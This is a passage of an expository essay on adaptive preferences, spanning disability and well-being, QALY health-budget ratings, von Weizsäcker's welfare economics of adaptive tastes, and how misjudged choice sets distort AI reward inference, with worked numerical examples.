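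The argument targets definitions like Nussbaum's, on which a preference is adaptive if it is for something the person should not prefer. A sceptic who used Elster's definition would not need to assume that disability is bad, but would need evidence that an unconscious process had changed Ruth's mind. The fact that her contentment came after her disability would not be enough. People also come to value their lives after they emigrate or have children, and we don't usually conclude that these events have distorted their judgement. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy concludes that whatever the right test for adaptive preferences is, we should apply it to disability in the same way as to other life-changing events.

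In *Precis of The Minority Body*, a summary of a book on physical disability, Barnes argues that habitually dismissing disabled people's testimony that they are content is a testimonial injustice, in which listeners wrongly give someone's word too little credit. Barnes defends the view that physical disability does not by itself make a life better or worse. This view still allows that a disability can be bad for a particular person in combination with other things, and even that disability often or always causes some harm.

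The charge of circularity defeats one reason for ignoring Ruth, but it does not show she is right about everything. She is in a good position to say whether she enjoys her days. It is harder for her to know whether she would have been happier without the accident, because she has to imagine five years that never happened. Her friend has to imagine them too, and knows less about what Ruth's life is like.

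Much of what disabled people report is also easy for others to check. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy quotes Connie Panzarino, who was mostly paralysed and needed an assistant to reposition her every twenty minutes. She ran a psychotherapy practice, owned a home, travelled, made art by mouth, and took a blender to restaurants so she could eat lobster with friends. Someone who thought her contentment was an illusion would have to explain which of these things was missing or worthless.

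### The condition and the exclusion

Ruth may be content with more than being unable to walk. Suppose the town hall has steps and no ramp. She used to go to council meetings, but she gave them up after the accident and now says she doesn't miss them. It seems right to accept her preference for singing over walking, but wrong for the council to conclude that the town hall needs no ramp.

In *What are Adaptive Preferences?*, Jessica Begon calls preferences that misrepresent a person's interests "well-being adaptive" and those that misrepresent what society owes her "justice adaptive". Ruth may be sensible to stop caring about meetings she can't get into, in which case her preference serves her interests. But it is still poor evidence about whether people need access to political life. Begon (2020), in *Disability, Rationality, and Justice*, adds that only well-being adaptive preferences are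 irrational, so the council can set Ruth's indifference aside without implying that she is irrational.

To identify a justice adaptive preference, Begon asks whether the person formed it while lacking a central capability of the kind Nussbaum lists. Unlike in Nussbaum's approach, a person's view counts even if she doesn't value the capability, as long as she has had it. A woman who has been able to take part in politics and finds it pointless gets a say on whether political participation belongs on the list, but a woman who was always shut out does not.

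Begon then divides disabilities by what causes the loss of capabilities. Deaf people necessarily miss some things, such as hearing music, but Begon doesn't count these as central capabilities. They lose central capabilities when schools, employers and public services make no provision for them. Many deaf people say that deafness enriches their lives, but few say this about being shut out of work. So a deaf woman's preference for her life without hearing raises no problem of justice, while her acceptance of unemployment might. Chronic pain and severe paralysis, by contrast, take away central capabilities whatever society does. Technology can change the cause of a loss. Someone who can't walk lacks mobility until she has a wheelchair, and after that her main obstacle is steps.

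Begon accepts the awkward consequence that deaf people would not be entitled to a cure for deafness if society had already removed every barrier they face. Many deaf people would be happy with this, but others would object, and Begon grants that it may seem callous. The rule is also unclear about people who become disabled as adults. If someone loses a central capability when she is paralysed at thirty, she forms her new preferences without it, which seems to disqualify them. But she had it for thirty years, and Begon says elsewhere that we should exclude only people who have never experienced the opportunity they reject. It makes more sense to count her preferences, because she has lived both with and without the capability.

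### Good for her now

Rosa Terlazzo, who criticised Nussbaum for treating a nun's convictions as a defect, also argues that an adapted preference need not be bad for the person who holds it. Some experiences change people so much that different things become good for them. At thirty-five, Ruth may get more from her choir than from a day in the hills, even if someone could take her there, because she has built her friendships and ambitions around singing.

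On Terlazzo's view, Ruth's preference for the choir can still be criticised from an earlier point in her life. When she left hospital, she could have developed in several directions. If the nearby paths had been passable in a wheelchair, she might have kept her love of the hills and ended up happier than she is. In that case, her preference is good for her as she is now, but a different change would have been better for her as she was then. This gives the council a reason to improve the paths for the next person who has an accident, though it gives nobody a reason to take Ruth out of her choir.

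### Losses that remain

Some philosophers reply that people who cope very well with a loss have still lost something. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Dan Brock accepts that disabled people may be satisfied with their lives, but argues that serious disabilities block valuable activities and leave people with less control over how they live. Ruth, for example, no longer sees the view from a summit. If such experiences are good for people whether or not they want them, her contentment does not replace them.

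Adrienne Asch and David Wasserman respond that people usually have more ways of getting the good things in life than they need. Someone who can't see sunsets can still love symphonies, and few people have time for all the beauty they could enjoy. This answer works well for a single loss but less well as losses add up. Jeff McMahan argues that if each disability were neutral, having all of them would be neutral too, which is impossible to believe. Asch and Wasserman can reply that the trouble begins only when someone is running out of alternatives. But then a person with one disability has fewer alternatives left if she loses another ability. If Ruth goes deaf, she will lose the choir, and she can't go back to walking in its place.

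The two sides are closer than they seem, since Barnes accepts that disability can cause harm and most of the critics accept that disabled people can live very well. They can also agree that Ruth's recovery does not excuse the driver who hit her. Barnes points out that disabling someone without consent interferes with her life, puts her through a difficult transition, and risks that she will never come to like the result.

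Courts face this problem when they set compensation for accident victims. Oswald and Powdthavee show that if a judge wants only to restore a victim's former level of well-being, the payment required falls as the victim adapts. But if compensation is also for lost abilities, the victim should not receive less because she has worked hard to build a new life.

### Whose ratings decide a health budget

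Health agencies have to judge how bad a condition is when deciding what to pay for. Many of them use the quality-adjusted life year, or QALY, which multiplies a length of time by a rating of the person's health, where 1 is full health and 0 is as bad as being dead. One way to get the rating is a time trade-off, in which an interviewer asks how many years in full health would be as good as ten years with the condition. Someone who answers "five" rates the condition at 0.5.

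People who have a condition generally rate living with it more favorably than people who only imagine having it. The public may picture the first months after an accident, which the panel studies suggest are the worst, and may not expect to adapt. England's National Institute for Health and Care Excellence has patients describe their own health on a questionnaire, but uses the public's ratings of how good or bad each state is. Sweden's agency for drug subsidies has traditionally preferred ratings from people who have the condition.

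Choosing between public and patient ratings can change which treatments get funded. Suppose the public rates paralysis at 0.5 and patients rate it at 0.8. One treatment cures paralysis, giving ten years of full health instead of ten years of paralysis. Another saves the life of a paralysed person, who then lives ten more years, still paralysed.

| Treatment | QALYs gained, using the public's rating | QALYs gained, using patients' rating |
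|---|---|---|
| Cure | 5 | 2 |
| Life-saving treatment | 5 | 8 |

Suppose each treatment costs £100,000 and the agency pays up to £30,000 per QALY. The agency would fund both if it used the public's rating, because each would cost £20,000 per QALY. With the patients' rating, it would reject the cure, at £50,000 per QALY, because the patients have adapted so well that they seem to have little left to gain. But the cost of the life-saving treatment falls to £12,500 per QALY, because the patients rate the years it saves more highly.

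Compared with patients' ratings, the public's ratings make cures look more valuable and disabled people's lives look less worth saving, so neither group's ratings always favour disabled people. Some critics propose counting every year of life a treatment adds equally, whatever the person's health. A treatment that extends a disabled person's life by ten years would then be credited with all ten. This avoids ranking disabled people's lives below others', but an agency would still need a rating to decide what a cure is worth.

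A high rating also doesn't show that patients have no interest in a cure. Ruth might be very satisfied with her life and still accept a cure tomorrow, or she might refuse because she dreads the operation and another upheaval. People may also want some treatments for a condition and reject others. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, most people with achondroplasia, a common form of dwarfism, would probably welcome a cure for the narrowing of the spine that can come with it, but many would decline hormones to make them taller. An agency cannot learn this from a single number for how bad it is to have achondroplasia.

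### What a program should make of Ruth's choices

Suppose a rehabilitation service uses a program to plan activities for its clients. The program has learned that people often lower their hopes after an injury, so it discounts any preference that changed afterwards. Ruth walked in the hills every weekend until she was thirty, and now asks only for lifts to choir practice. The program infers that she really wants to be back in the hills, and offers her hours of training with a robotic walking frame instead of the lifts. Ruth would be right to complain. The program correctly detected that her preference had adapted, but wrongly inferred that she was mistaken about what is good for her.

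A program that discounts every adapted preference will keep misjudging people who are right about their own lives. It will also tend to overrule disabled people more often than others, because their circumstances have changed more, and this will look like caution. If the developers used the public's low ratings of disability to decide which preferences to correct, they would make the problem worse, because the program would then repeat the reasoning that Barnes calls circular.

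The program would also go wrong if it took all of Ruth's choices at face value. Because she never asks for a lift to the town hall, it would report to the council that disabled residents have no interest in its meetings. Begon's distinction suggests that the program should book the lifts to choir practice because Ruth wants them, but should not treat her silence about the meetings as evidence that nobody needs a ramp. It could also tell her when a ramp opens or a new treatment becomes available, and let her decide whether it interests her.

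## A consumer whose tastes follow what she already has

Ruth preferred the hills while she could walk in them and the choir once she had joined it. Economists who judge a change by people's preferences have trouble with cases like hers, because the change also alters those preferences. In *Freedom, Wealth and Adaptive Preferences* (2013), Carl Christian von Weizsäcker compares this to measuring a table with a rod whose length depends on the length of the table. He believes this is why economists have so stubbornly assumed that tastes are fixed.

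Von Weizsäcker, the economist whose bread and wine example Elster borrowed, first published on the problem in 1971. He argues that changing tastes can still be a useful measure of welfare if we know how they change. He proposes that people's tastes shift towards whatever they currently have, and he calls such tastes adaptive.

### Tastes that tilt towards the present

In the theory, a basket describes a person's situation by listing how much of each good she consumes. If she keeps the same basket for long enough, her tastes settle, and von Weizsäcker calls the result the preferences induced by that basket. Her preferences are adaptive if, for any two baskets x and y, whenever she prefers y to x with the tastes induced by x, she also prefers y to x with the tastes induced by y. For example, if someone with adaptive preferences lives in Berlin but would rather live in Paris, she will still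 prefer Paris after moving there and getting used to it.

Tastes can meet the condition for any reason, such as habit, the trouble of switching, or ignorance of the alternatives. Fixed tastes also meet it, since they are the same in Berlin as in Paris.

Von Weizsäcker (2012), in *Democracy, the Market, and Human Behaviour*, supports the tilt with an experiment in which a teacher gives coffee mugs to a randomly chosen half of a class. On average, the students with mugs value them substantially more than the students without. Research on consumer demand also finds that people tend to buy more of what they bought before. But the tilt may not be universal, since the experiment with lotteries found no sign that people came to like what they had chosen.

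### Two baskets

Suppose Nora drinks 12 litres of tea and 3 of coffee a month (basket A). Basket B has 7 litres of tea and 8 of coffee. Leaving ties aside, her tastes could depend on her basket in four ways.

| When used to A, she prefers | When used to B, she prefers | What she does if she can choose | Are her preferences adaptive? |
|---|---|---|---|
| B | B | Ends up with B | Yes |
| A | A | Ends up with A | Yes |
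| A | B | Keeps whichever she has | Yes |
| B | A | Swaps for ever | No |

In the last row, Nora always wants the other basket, so her tastes are what Elster calls counter-adaptive. She swaps A for B, gets used to B, and swaps back. Each swap is an improvement by her tastes at the time, but she ends up where she started. She could also lose money. In von Weizsäcker's example, a man sells his piano for €500, then misses it and pays €700 for an identical one. If someone then gives him €200, he has exactly what he had at first, though he welcomed every step. Von Weizsäcker argues that such people would be easy to exploit, so learning and natural selection should have made them rare.

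If Nora prefers to keep whichever basket she has, as in the third row, nobody can lead her in a circle. But an economist who consults only her present tastes will always advise her to keep it, even if the other basket is better. Von Weizsäcker finds this unsatisfactory because economists have traditionally looked for ways to improve people's lives. He asks whether she could get from one basket to the other in smaller steps.

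### An improvement sequence

In an improvement sequence, a person prefers each new basket to the one before it, by her tastes at the time. Her tastes then adjust before the next step. For example, suppose Nora scores any basket by the following rule, adapted from an example by von Weizsäcker.

score = (tea she is used to ÷ tea in the basket) + (coffee she is used to ÷ coffee in the basket)

Lower scores are better. Her usual basket always scores 1 + 1 = 2, so she accepts any offer that scores less than 2.

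| Nora is used to | She is offered | Score | Her answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 tea, 3 coffee | 7 tea, 8 coffee | 2.09 | No |
| 12 tea, 3 coffee | 9 tea, 5 coffee | 1.93 | Yes |
| 9 tea, 5 coffee | 7 tea, 8 coffee | 1.91 | Yes |
| 7 tea, 8 coffee | 12 tea, 3 coffee | 3.25 | No |

Nora refuses to go straight from A to B, but she will go there in two steps. Once she is used to B, she won't go back to A, either directly or through a series of smaller steps, because every step she accepts raises the product of her litres of tea and her litres of coffee. That product is 36 for A, 45 for the basket in between and 56 for B. A sum of two positive numbers is never less than twice the square root of their product, so an offer can score below 2 only if it has a larger product of tea and coffee than her current basket. She can therefore never return to any basket she has left.

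The product also ranks all the baskets. Nora can get from any basket to one with a larger product by steps she would accept, provided the steps are small enough. This ranking stays the same however her tastes change, so it could serve as the fixed standard that economists were missing. By this standard, B is better than A, but Nora will stay with A if B is the only offer she ever gets.

### The two theorems

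Von Weizsäcker proves that this works for a wide class of tastes. Theorem 1 establishes that if preferences are adaptive, no improvement sequence leads back to its starting point. It needs three further conditions:

- Continuity: small changes in the baskets or in her tastes do not suddenly reverse a strict preference.
- Non-satiation: she always prefers a basket that has more of everything.
- Regularity: if we draw a curve through all the baskets she likes exactly as much as a given one, and draw it again after her tastes change, the two curves either coincide or meet only at that basket. With more than two goods, von Weizsäcker also assumes, roughly, that if she can get from x to z by way of y, she can also get there by way of some mixture of x and z.

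Without such conditions, adaptive preferences can lead someone in a circle. Suppose there are only three baskets, A, B and C. Someone used to A ranks them B, A, C, from best to worst. Someone used to B ranks them C, B, A, and someone used to C ranks them A, C, B. These preferences are adaptive, since a person who moves to a basket she prefers still prefers it to the old one once she is used to it, but they lead her from A to B to C and back to A. The theorem therefore gives no guarantee for choices between a few indivisible things, such as three jobs.

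The proof is simple if we can measure a person's satisfaction on one scale and she is always most satisfied with a basket when she is used to it. Each step in an improvement sequence raises her satisfaction, and getting used to the new basket never lowers it. She therefore can't end up back at her first basket and fully used to it, because she would have to be both as satisfied as she was at the start and more satisfied. The general proof is much longer because it uses only rankings. It also assumes that tastes catch up with each basket before the next step. For tastes that change continuously, von Weizsäcker also assumes that a person never becomes less satisfied with a basket while she keeps it.

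Theorem 2 goes in the other direction, from the absence of circles to adaptive preferences. It assumes continuity, non-satiation and the absence of circles. It also assumes that with a given income and given prices, a person always ends up with the same basket, whatever her tastes were at first. It follows that her preferences are adaptive, so under the right conditions adaptation and the absence of circles imply each other. It also follows that there is a function V that gives every basket a number, with V(y) greater than V(x) exactly when an improvement sequence leads from x to y. In Nora's case, V is the product of tea and coffee. The summary of *Adaptive Preferences and Institutional Stability* (von Weizsäcker 2014) claims that improvement sequences can be a basis for welfare economics if and only if preferences are adaptive.

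The assumption about where people end up may often fail. Von Weizsäcker suggests that Britain, Germany and Switzerland each strongly prefer their own way of paying for health care. If one system is better than the other two, two of the countries could gain by switching, but their voters would not agree to it. His only evidence for this is that the preferences are strong, and each system may simply suit its country. But he expects such preferences to make democracies cautious. In *The Normative Co-evolution of the Market Economy and Democracy* (2017), he argues that they would lead to stagnation without a market economy. In a market, a company can launch a product that most people would have voted against, and they may come to like it.

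### What leaving and staying reveal

The model also has an implication for learning people's preferences from their choices, though von Weizsäcker does not put it this way. If preferences are adaptive, a consumer's decision to leave a basket she is used to is strong evidence for the new one, while a decision to stay is only weak evidence for the old one.

Suppose Nora is used to A, and someone offers her B. If she takes it, and we rule out the perpetual swapper, only the first of the four patterns fits. She prefers B even though being used to A tilts her towards A, so she will still prefer B once she is used to it. If she refuses, she may prefer A whichever basket she is used to, or she may just prefer the one she has.

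Suppose 100 people are used to A. Of these, 30 always prefer B, 40 always prefer A, and 30 prefer whichever they are used to. If we offer them all B, 30 will accept and 70 will refuse. Those who accept will be glad they did, but 30 of those who refuse would also come to prefer B once they were used to it. If we instead force all 100 to switch and ask them later, 60 will say they prefer B. The majority changes from A to B, and we can't tell from either vote alone how many people prefer whichever they are used to.

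Von Weizsäcker (2005) discusses public projects in *The Welfare Economics of Adaptive Preferences*. Under his assumptions, if people favour a project before it begins, they will also favour it afterwards, but they may reject many projects that they would later have been glad of. He explains that an improvement has to be large enough to outweigh a person's resistance to change.

It therefore matters how people came to have what they now prefer. Von Weizsäcker mentions that Prussian kings worked hard to get their subjects to eat potatoes, perhaps partly by force, and that the Prussians then preferred potatoes to other staples. Their later preference is weak evidence that potatoes were better for them, because they might have grown equally fond of something else. The women in Andhra Pradesh did not want to give up clean water once they had it, but their earlier request for it is stronger evidence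 that it was good for them, even if a government programme had encouraged them to ask.

An observer has to check that someone who leaves has really changed her basket. A woman who eats fish after several days of meat may only want variety. Von Weizsäcker deals with this by measuring consumption over periods long enough to include both, and an observer could wait to see whether the change lasts. The person must also have been free to stay and have known what she was choosing. If she leaves because of a false advertisement, she may regret it at once.

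Buying the same things, even for years, is weak evidence that a consumer likes them better than the alternatives. Suppose a shop's program counts every month in which Nora buys mostly tea as another sign that she likes it better than coffee. After five years it will assign a very high probability to that conclusion. But if nobody has offered her anything else, it has learned almost nothing about whether she would prefer buying mostly coffee once she was used to it. It would learn more by offering her slightly more coffee and seeing whether she keeps buying it.

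### Vanberg's objections

In his 2014 comment *Adaptive Preferences, Normative Individualism, and Individual Liberty*, the economist Christoph Vanberg doubts that the end of an improvement sequence is always better than its beginning. Von Weizsäcker relies here on what he calls the Improvement Axiom, which says that people would rather follow an improvement sequence than keep their present basket for ever, even though they know their tastes will change along the way. This is plausible for learning the piano, but Vanberg points out that it is much less plausible for alcohol and tobacco, which are also good examples of adaptive preferences. A man who has one drink on a Saturday may prefer two. Once he is used to two, he may prefer three, and so on. He welcomes every step, but he might never have started if he had seen the whole sequence in advance.

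This also means that when someone leaves a state she is used to, we can conclude that she prefers the new one by both sets of tastes, but not that it is good for her. Von Weizsäcker suggests that an addicted smoker may be stuck with a worse basket and need help to leave it. But his ranking supports this only if the smoker could reach a life without cigarettes through an improvement sequence. If the smoker had instead taken up smoking through such a sequence, the ranking would put smoking higher.

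Vanberg's other main objection is about who decides what is better. Nora, who is used to tea, refuses to go straight to basket B. The ranking still puts B above A, because she could get there by steps she would accept. Vanberg worries that an official who trusted the ranking might conclude that she is wrong about her own interests and force her to switch, as a parent might make a child practise the piano. She would probably defend the switch afterwards, but the Prussians also defended theirs. Vanberg argues that if the aim is to protect people's freedom, we should let them choose for themselves, which requires neither a single correct ranking nor adaptive preferences.

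Von Weizsäcker wants to protect freedom, and insists that a person's choice is legitimate simply because it is hers. The safest way to reconcile this with the theory is to use the ranking only to decide what to offer. The ranking would then be a reason to offer Nora a little more coffee, but she could stop at any point. This would not help the drinker, who needs to know where the steps lead before he takes the first one.

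The most recent full statement of the theory, von Weizsäcker's *Freedom and Adaptive Preferences* (2024), keeps the emphasis on freedom. It argues that a society of free citizens needs an economics based on what individuals prefer. It also holds that many experimental findings that contradict fixed preferences are consistent with adaptive ones. The book also covers how people influence one another, and treats imitation as a form of adaptive preference.

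Advertising is a harder case. Economists traditionally regarded the tastes people had before seeing a persuasive advertisement as their true ones. In 2013, von Weizsäcker objected that if tastes normally change with experience, there is no reason to favor the earlier ones. He suggested asking whether an advertisement keeps people at a worse basket when they would otherwise have settled at a better one. The same question applies to AI systems that change their users' tastes. This test relies on the ranking of baskets, so it can mislead if the ranking is wrong in cases like smoking.

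### Two senses of "adaptive"

Von Weizsäcker wrote in 2005 that his use of "adaptive" is closely related to Elster's. Both describe people who come to value what they have over what they lack. But Elster thinks this makes people's preferences a poor guide to their welfare, whereas von Weizsäcker thinks it makes judgements about welfare possible. Elster's view is still the usual one in philosophy. In *Adaptive Preferences, Self-expression and Preference-based Freedom Rankings*, Costella discusses the worry that measuring people's freedom by their preferences may count them as freer merely because they have adapted, but concludes that no remedy is needed.

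Both views can be right because Elster mostly writes about people who have come to accept their situation, while von Weizsäcker builds his ranking from the moves people make away from theirs. When the villager who has spent ten years without a late bus says she would rather stay at home, Elster would distrust her preference, and the model also implies that it is weak evidence. If a late bus starts running and she begins going to concerts every month, she is going against her habits, so there is much less reason to distrust that choice.

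Elster's ban on reversed preferences leads to a similar result. If Nora chooses to switch from A to B, her ranking does not reverse, because by the definition of adaptive preferences she prefers B both before and after the switch. Her ranking does reverse if someone forces her to switch and she then comes to prefer B.

The model is less useful for people who never get an offer. The woman who has been used to hunger all her life has had no chance to leave it, so her choices cannot show that she would be better off with more food. Von Weizsäcker's theory still implies that she would be better off with more of everything, but only because it assumes non-satiation, meaning that more is always better.

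## A robot that misjudges what a shopper could have chosen

People's choices reveal little about how they value an option they were never offered, and an observer who wrongly believes they had that option may conclude the opposite of the truth. *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference* (Freedman, Shah and Dragan, 2020) gives the example of a robot that watches someone shop for peanuts. The shop sells an expensive packet with flashy packaging and a cheaper, duller packet with more peanuts. The shopper notices only the flashy packet and buys it. The robot assumes she saw both and rejected the cheap one, so it infers she likes flashy packaging, high prices and fewer peanuts.

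The shopper would have bought the cheap packet if she had seen it, so her preferences have not adapted to anything. The robot's only mistake is counting that packet among the things she could have bought.

### From a choice to a reward function

To learn from a purchase, the robot needs a rule that links what people want to what they do. Freedman and colleagues use a standard one, which gives the probability that a person chooses option c:

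P(c) = exp(β × reward of c) ÷ sum of exp(β × reward) over every option in the set

Here exp(x) is e (about 2.72) raised to the power x. β measures how reliably the person picks the better option. If β is zero, she picks at random, and if it is very large, she nearly always picks the best.

Economists call this rule the multinomial logit and AI researchers call it softmax. Rawat and Rust (2026), in *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, explain that the two fields independently arrived at very similar mathematics but account for the randomness differently. Economists usually assume that people pick their best option, but partly for reasons an observer cannot see. The largest published application that Rawat and Rust know of comes from Google Maps, where researchers fitted a model with 360 million parameters to 110 million trips and improved the quality of recommended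 routes by 16–24%. Google presumably had a good record of which roads the drivers could have taken, whereas the peanut robot has no comparable record of the shopper's options.

The robot then reasons backwards with Bayes' rule. It gives a weight to each reward function that the shopper might have, and revises the weights after every choice:

new weight = old weight × P(c) under that reward function, rescaled so that all the weights add up to 1

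A wrong option set distorts the robot's inference through the sum in the first formula. If the robot wrongly includes the cheap packet in that sum, it judges that a person who likes cheap peanuts is unlikely to have bought the flashy ones. It therefore shifts weight towards reward functions that favour flashy packets.

### Mistaken lists in a world of lava

Sometimes a person does something not on the robot's list of options. Freedman and colleagues set this case aside because the robot can detect that its list is wrong and fall back on some safe behaviour. They sort the remaining errors by whether the person could have taken the best option across both lists, and by how the robot's list differs from the real one.

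They tested each kind of error in simulations on four grids of 20 by 20 squares, some of which contained lava. A simulated person demonstrated the best route on her own list. The robot inferred from this how much she minded lava and delay, then planned its own route. The table shows the average regret over 24 trials of each kind. Regret is how much less reward a robot earned with the wrong list than it would have earned with the right list after seeing the same demonstration. It is negative if the mistake happened to help.

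| Could the person take the best option? | The robot's list | Average regret |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | Leaves out some of her options | 0.04 |
| Yes | Adds options she did not have | −0.04 |
| Yes | Does both | −0.001 |
| No | Adds options she did not have | 0.23 |
| No | Does both | 2.06 |

The median regret was zero for every kind of error, so a wrong list often made no difference to the robot's performance. But when the best option was missing and the robot's list both added options and left others out, one trial had a regret of 24.7. When the robot only added options, regret never rose above 1.7.

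The experimenters drew the lists in these trials at random. They also tried one realistic bias on a fifth grid, where the simulated person considered only routes that ended at the goal, as people might if they take "goal" to mean the end of the journey. The robot also considered a route that avoided the lava and never reached the goal. That extra route produced a regret of 0.67 because the robot assumed the person had considered and rejected it.

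### When mistakes cancel out and when they do not

The averages in the first two rows of the table are equal and opposite, and Freedman and colleagues prove that they must be. Suppose a shopper would buy walnuts from either a short shelf or a long one. One robot assumes that she had the long shelf when she had the short one, and another robot makes the reverse mistake. Both see her buy walnuts, so each ends up with the beliefs that the other should have had. If the first robot loses 3 points of reward because of its mistake, the second gains 3 points. When the two mistakes are equally likely, the expected regret is therefore zero.

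The proof requires that the person would make the same choice from both lists. A villager who dislikes concerts meets this condition, since she stays at home with or without a late bus. But a villager who would go if there were a late bus does not, so we have no reason to expect a robot's errors about her to cancel out if it ignores the timetable.

The worst errors happen when the person's choice is the worst option on the robot's list. In one of the paper's examples, the person has only two routes, both bad, and takes the one with slightly less lava. Every other route on the robot's list is shorter and crosses less lava, so the robot concludes that she wants to walk a long way through lava.

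Freedman and colleagues suggest giving the robot a long list of options, because a list that includes all the person's real options will usually contain something worse than what she chose. But this assumes she had at least two options. The peanut shopper in effect had one, and it was the worse of the two on the robot's list. A villager without a late bus is in the same position. Adding terrible options to the list would limit the harm, because the robot would at least learn that she prefers an evening at home to standing in the rain, but it would still wrongly conclude that she prefers home to a concert.

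### Fifty evenings at home

An example with invented figures shows the size of the error. Suppose the villager values either a concert (A) or an evening at home (B) 2 units more than the other, β is 1, and the robot starts with even odds on which she prefers. Exp(2) is about 7.4, so if she can get to the concert, she will stay at home with probability 1 ÷ (1 + 7.4), or 0.12, if she prefers the concert, and 0.88 if she prefers home. If there is no bus, she will stay at home with probability 1 whichever she prefers.

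The table gives the probability each of three robots assigns to her liking concerts. One is certain she could have gone every evening, one knows she never could, and one is 90% sure she could.

| Evenings at home | Certain she could go | 90% sure she could go | Knows she could not go |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 1 | 0.12 | 0.19 | 0.5 |
| 5 | 0.00005 | 0.15 | 0.5 |
| 20 | Almost 0 | 0.37 | 0.5 |
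| 50 | Almost 0 | 0.50 | 0.5 |

Each evening at home multiplies the first robot's odds against her preferring concerts by 7.4, so after five evenings they are about 22,000 to 1. If a late bus then started running, she would have to go to five concerts in a row to bring the robot back to even odds. In the lava grids, adding options tended to leave the robot less confident than it should have been, but here one added option makes it far too confident.

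The second robot has a little doubt about the bus, which prevents most of this error. At first it treats her evenings at home as evidence that she prefers home to concerts. But under the choice rule, even someone with that preference would go to a concert about one evening in eight if she could, so fifty evenings without one suggest that she can't. This correction relies on the assumed rate of exceptions. If she stays home every evening out of habit, the robot will wrongly conclude that there is no bus.

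Young children seem to make this kind of allowance. In *The Child as Econometrician*, Lucas, Griffiths and colleagues (2014) reanalysed an experiment in which three- and four-year-olds watched a squirrel puppet take five red discs from a box. The children were then shown a disc and two other toys and asked to pick the one the squirrel liked, and later did the same with new objects. When the box had held only discs, they picked the disc an average of 0.96 times out of 2. This rose to 1.29 when half the toys in the box were discs, and to 1.67 when only 18% were. The choice rule above predicts this pattern well.

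Guessing would produce an average of 0.67, so the children may have treated the squirrel's choice as weak evidence of what it liked even when the box held only discs, although the difference was not statistically significant. Lucas and colleagues suggest that the children may have thought the squirrel could have taken nothing. *Do Great Minds Prefer Alike?* describes studies in which infants make a similar distinction. When a moving figure repeatedly approached one object while another was present, infants looked longer if it later changed its target, as if this surprised them. They did not look longer if the first object had been the only one there.

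Researchers have begun to set language models similar problems. *Towards Machine Theory of Mind with Large Language Model-Augmented Inverse Planning* (2025) varies which restaurants are open to a hungry walker, so a model must account for the closed ones when it infers the walker's favourite. Sometimes the right answer is that the evidence does not show what the person prefers, as it is for the robot that knows there is no bus. *Preference Reasoning under Indeterminacy in Large Language Models* (2026) found that leading models systematically fail to distinguish cases where a user's stated preferences determine what to do from cases where they do not, so an assistant built on such a model may act on a preference it has made up.

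### Working out what was open

In practice, nobody gives the robot a correct list of the shopper's options. Economists have the same problem, and *Heterogeneous Choice Sets and Preferences* (2019) observes that the basic argument for inferring preferences from choices fails when an analyst can't see the options. One remedy is to estimate the options and the preferences together from repeated choices. Aguiar and Kashaev (2019), in *Identification and Estimation of Discrete Choice Models with Unobserved Choice Sets*, show that this is possible if the record of people's choices is long enough or if there are not too many possible option sets. They also found that ignoring hidden differences in options can bias the estimated preferences of households buying breakfast cereal.

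Inferring preferences from choices gets harder when the options people see depend on what they like. *Choice Set Confounding in Discrete Choice* (Tomlinson, Ugander and Benson, 2021) gives an example about choosing pets, scaled up here to 160 people. There are 40 cat people, who choose a dog a quarter of the time, and 120 dog people, who choose a dog three quarters of the time. Nobody wants a fish. A shop offers a cat or a dog to 30 people of each kind, and a cat, a dog or a fish to the remaining 10 cat people and 90 dog people.

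| Offer | Cat people | Dog people | Share who choose a dog |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cat or dog | 30 | 30 | 50% |
| Cat, dog or fish | 10 | 90 | 70% |

It looks as if seeing a fish makes people want a dog. An analyst who knows which people are cat people can correct this by giving more weight to people who were unlikely to get the offer they got. A dog person had a one in four chance of getting the first offer, so her choice from it counts four times. A cat person had a three in four chance, so hers counts one and a third times. After reweighting, the share who choose a dog is 62.5% for both offers, which is the true average.

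Tomlinson and colleagues found signs of the same problem in hotel bookings. Travel sites show many people hotels that already suit them, and they then book the cheapest, so the raw data overstate how much they care about price. But reweighting cannot help in the villager's case, because she had no chance of getting to a concert and so there are no choices to reweight.

Newer methods infer constraints and rewards at the same time. In *Multi-Objective Constraint Inference using Inverse reinforcement learning*, Shah, Lisowska and colleagues (2026) simulated walkers who crossed a small grid to the same goal. Some loved grass and some loved rocks, but none could enter water. The program received 20 walks with no information about each walker's tastes. It grouped the walks by apparent taste, then marked an unvisited square as forbidden if doing so made the walks as a whole sufficiently more probable.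 The idea is that if people with opposite tastes all avoid a convenient shortcut, something is probably blocking it.

On a grid of 25 squares, the error in the inferred constraints was 0.027, compared with 0.25 and 0.36 for two earlier methods. Over 50 runs, the program found about 96% of the forbidden squares, and about 87% of the squares it marked were forbidden. The squares it marked wrongly were ordinary ones that the walkers had no reason to visit. A version that assumed everyone had the same taste did nearly as well, at 94% and 86%, so the contrast between tastes contributed little here. The method assumes that the constraints are absolute and the same for everyone, and a user has to specify how many kinds of taste there are.

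In the village, such a program might detect that jazz lovers and opera lovers both stay at home, and correctly infer that something keeps them from the concert hall. It might also wrongly infer that something bars them from a dull museum that nobody wants to see. Even if it is right about the concert hall, it has only learned to ignore the evenings at home and still can't identify who likes concerts.

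### Two people who now choose alike

A robot that knows a late bus now runs every night still can't tell from a villager's choices whether she never liked concerts or stopped liking them while there was no bus. If she now prefers home by 2 units in either case, the probability that she stays home on a given evening is 0.88 under both explanations, so watching her for longer doesn't change the odds between them.

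Choices from before the bus stopped could tell them apart, but only if the robot allows for changes in taste. Suppose one villager went to a concert on five evenings before the service ended and has stayed home on five evenings since it returned. A robot that assumes her taste is fixed will multiply the odds that she prefers concerts by 7.4 five times, then divide them by 7.4 five times, and end up back at even odds. A robot that estimates her taste separately for each period will be almost certain that she used to prefer concerts and now prefers home.

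Long records are also hard to interpret because people may repeat a choice out of habit or because they have always liked the same thing. Dano, Honoré and Weidner (2026), in *Dynamic Panel Multinomial Logit Models*, separated the two in 47,933 soft drink purchases by 8,100 American households in 2019. About 59% of purchases were of the same type of drink as the one before. A model that ignored hidden differences in households' tastes put the effect of habit between 1.5 and 2.5, on the scale of the rewards in the choice rule. Allowing each household its own lasting tastes lowered the estimates to between 0.02 and 0.29. With this change, having bought cola last time raises the odds of choosing it over another drink by about 15%, whereas the simpler model implied that it more than quadruples them.

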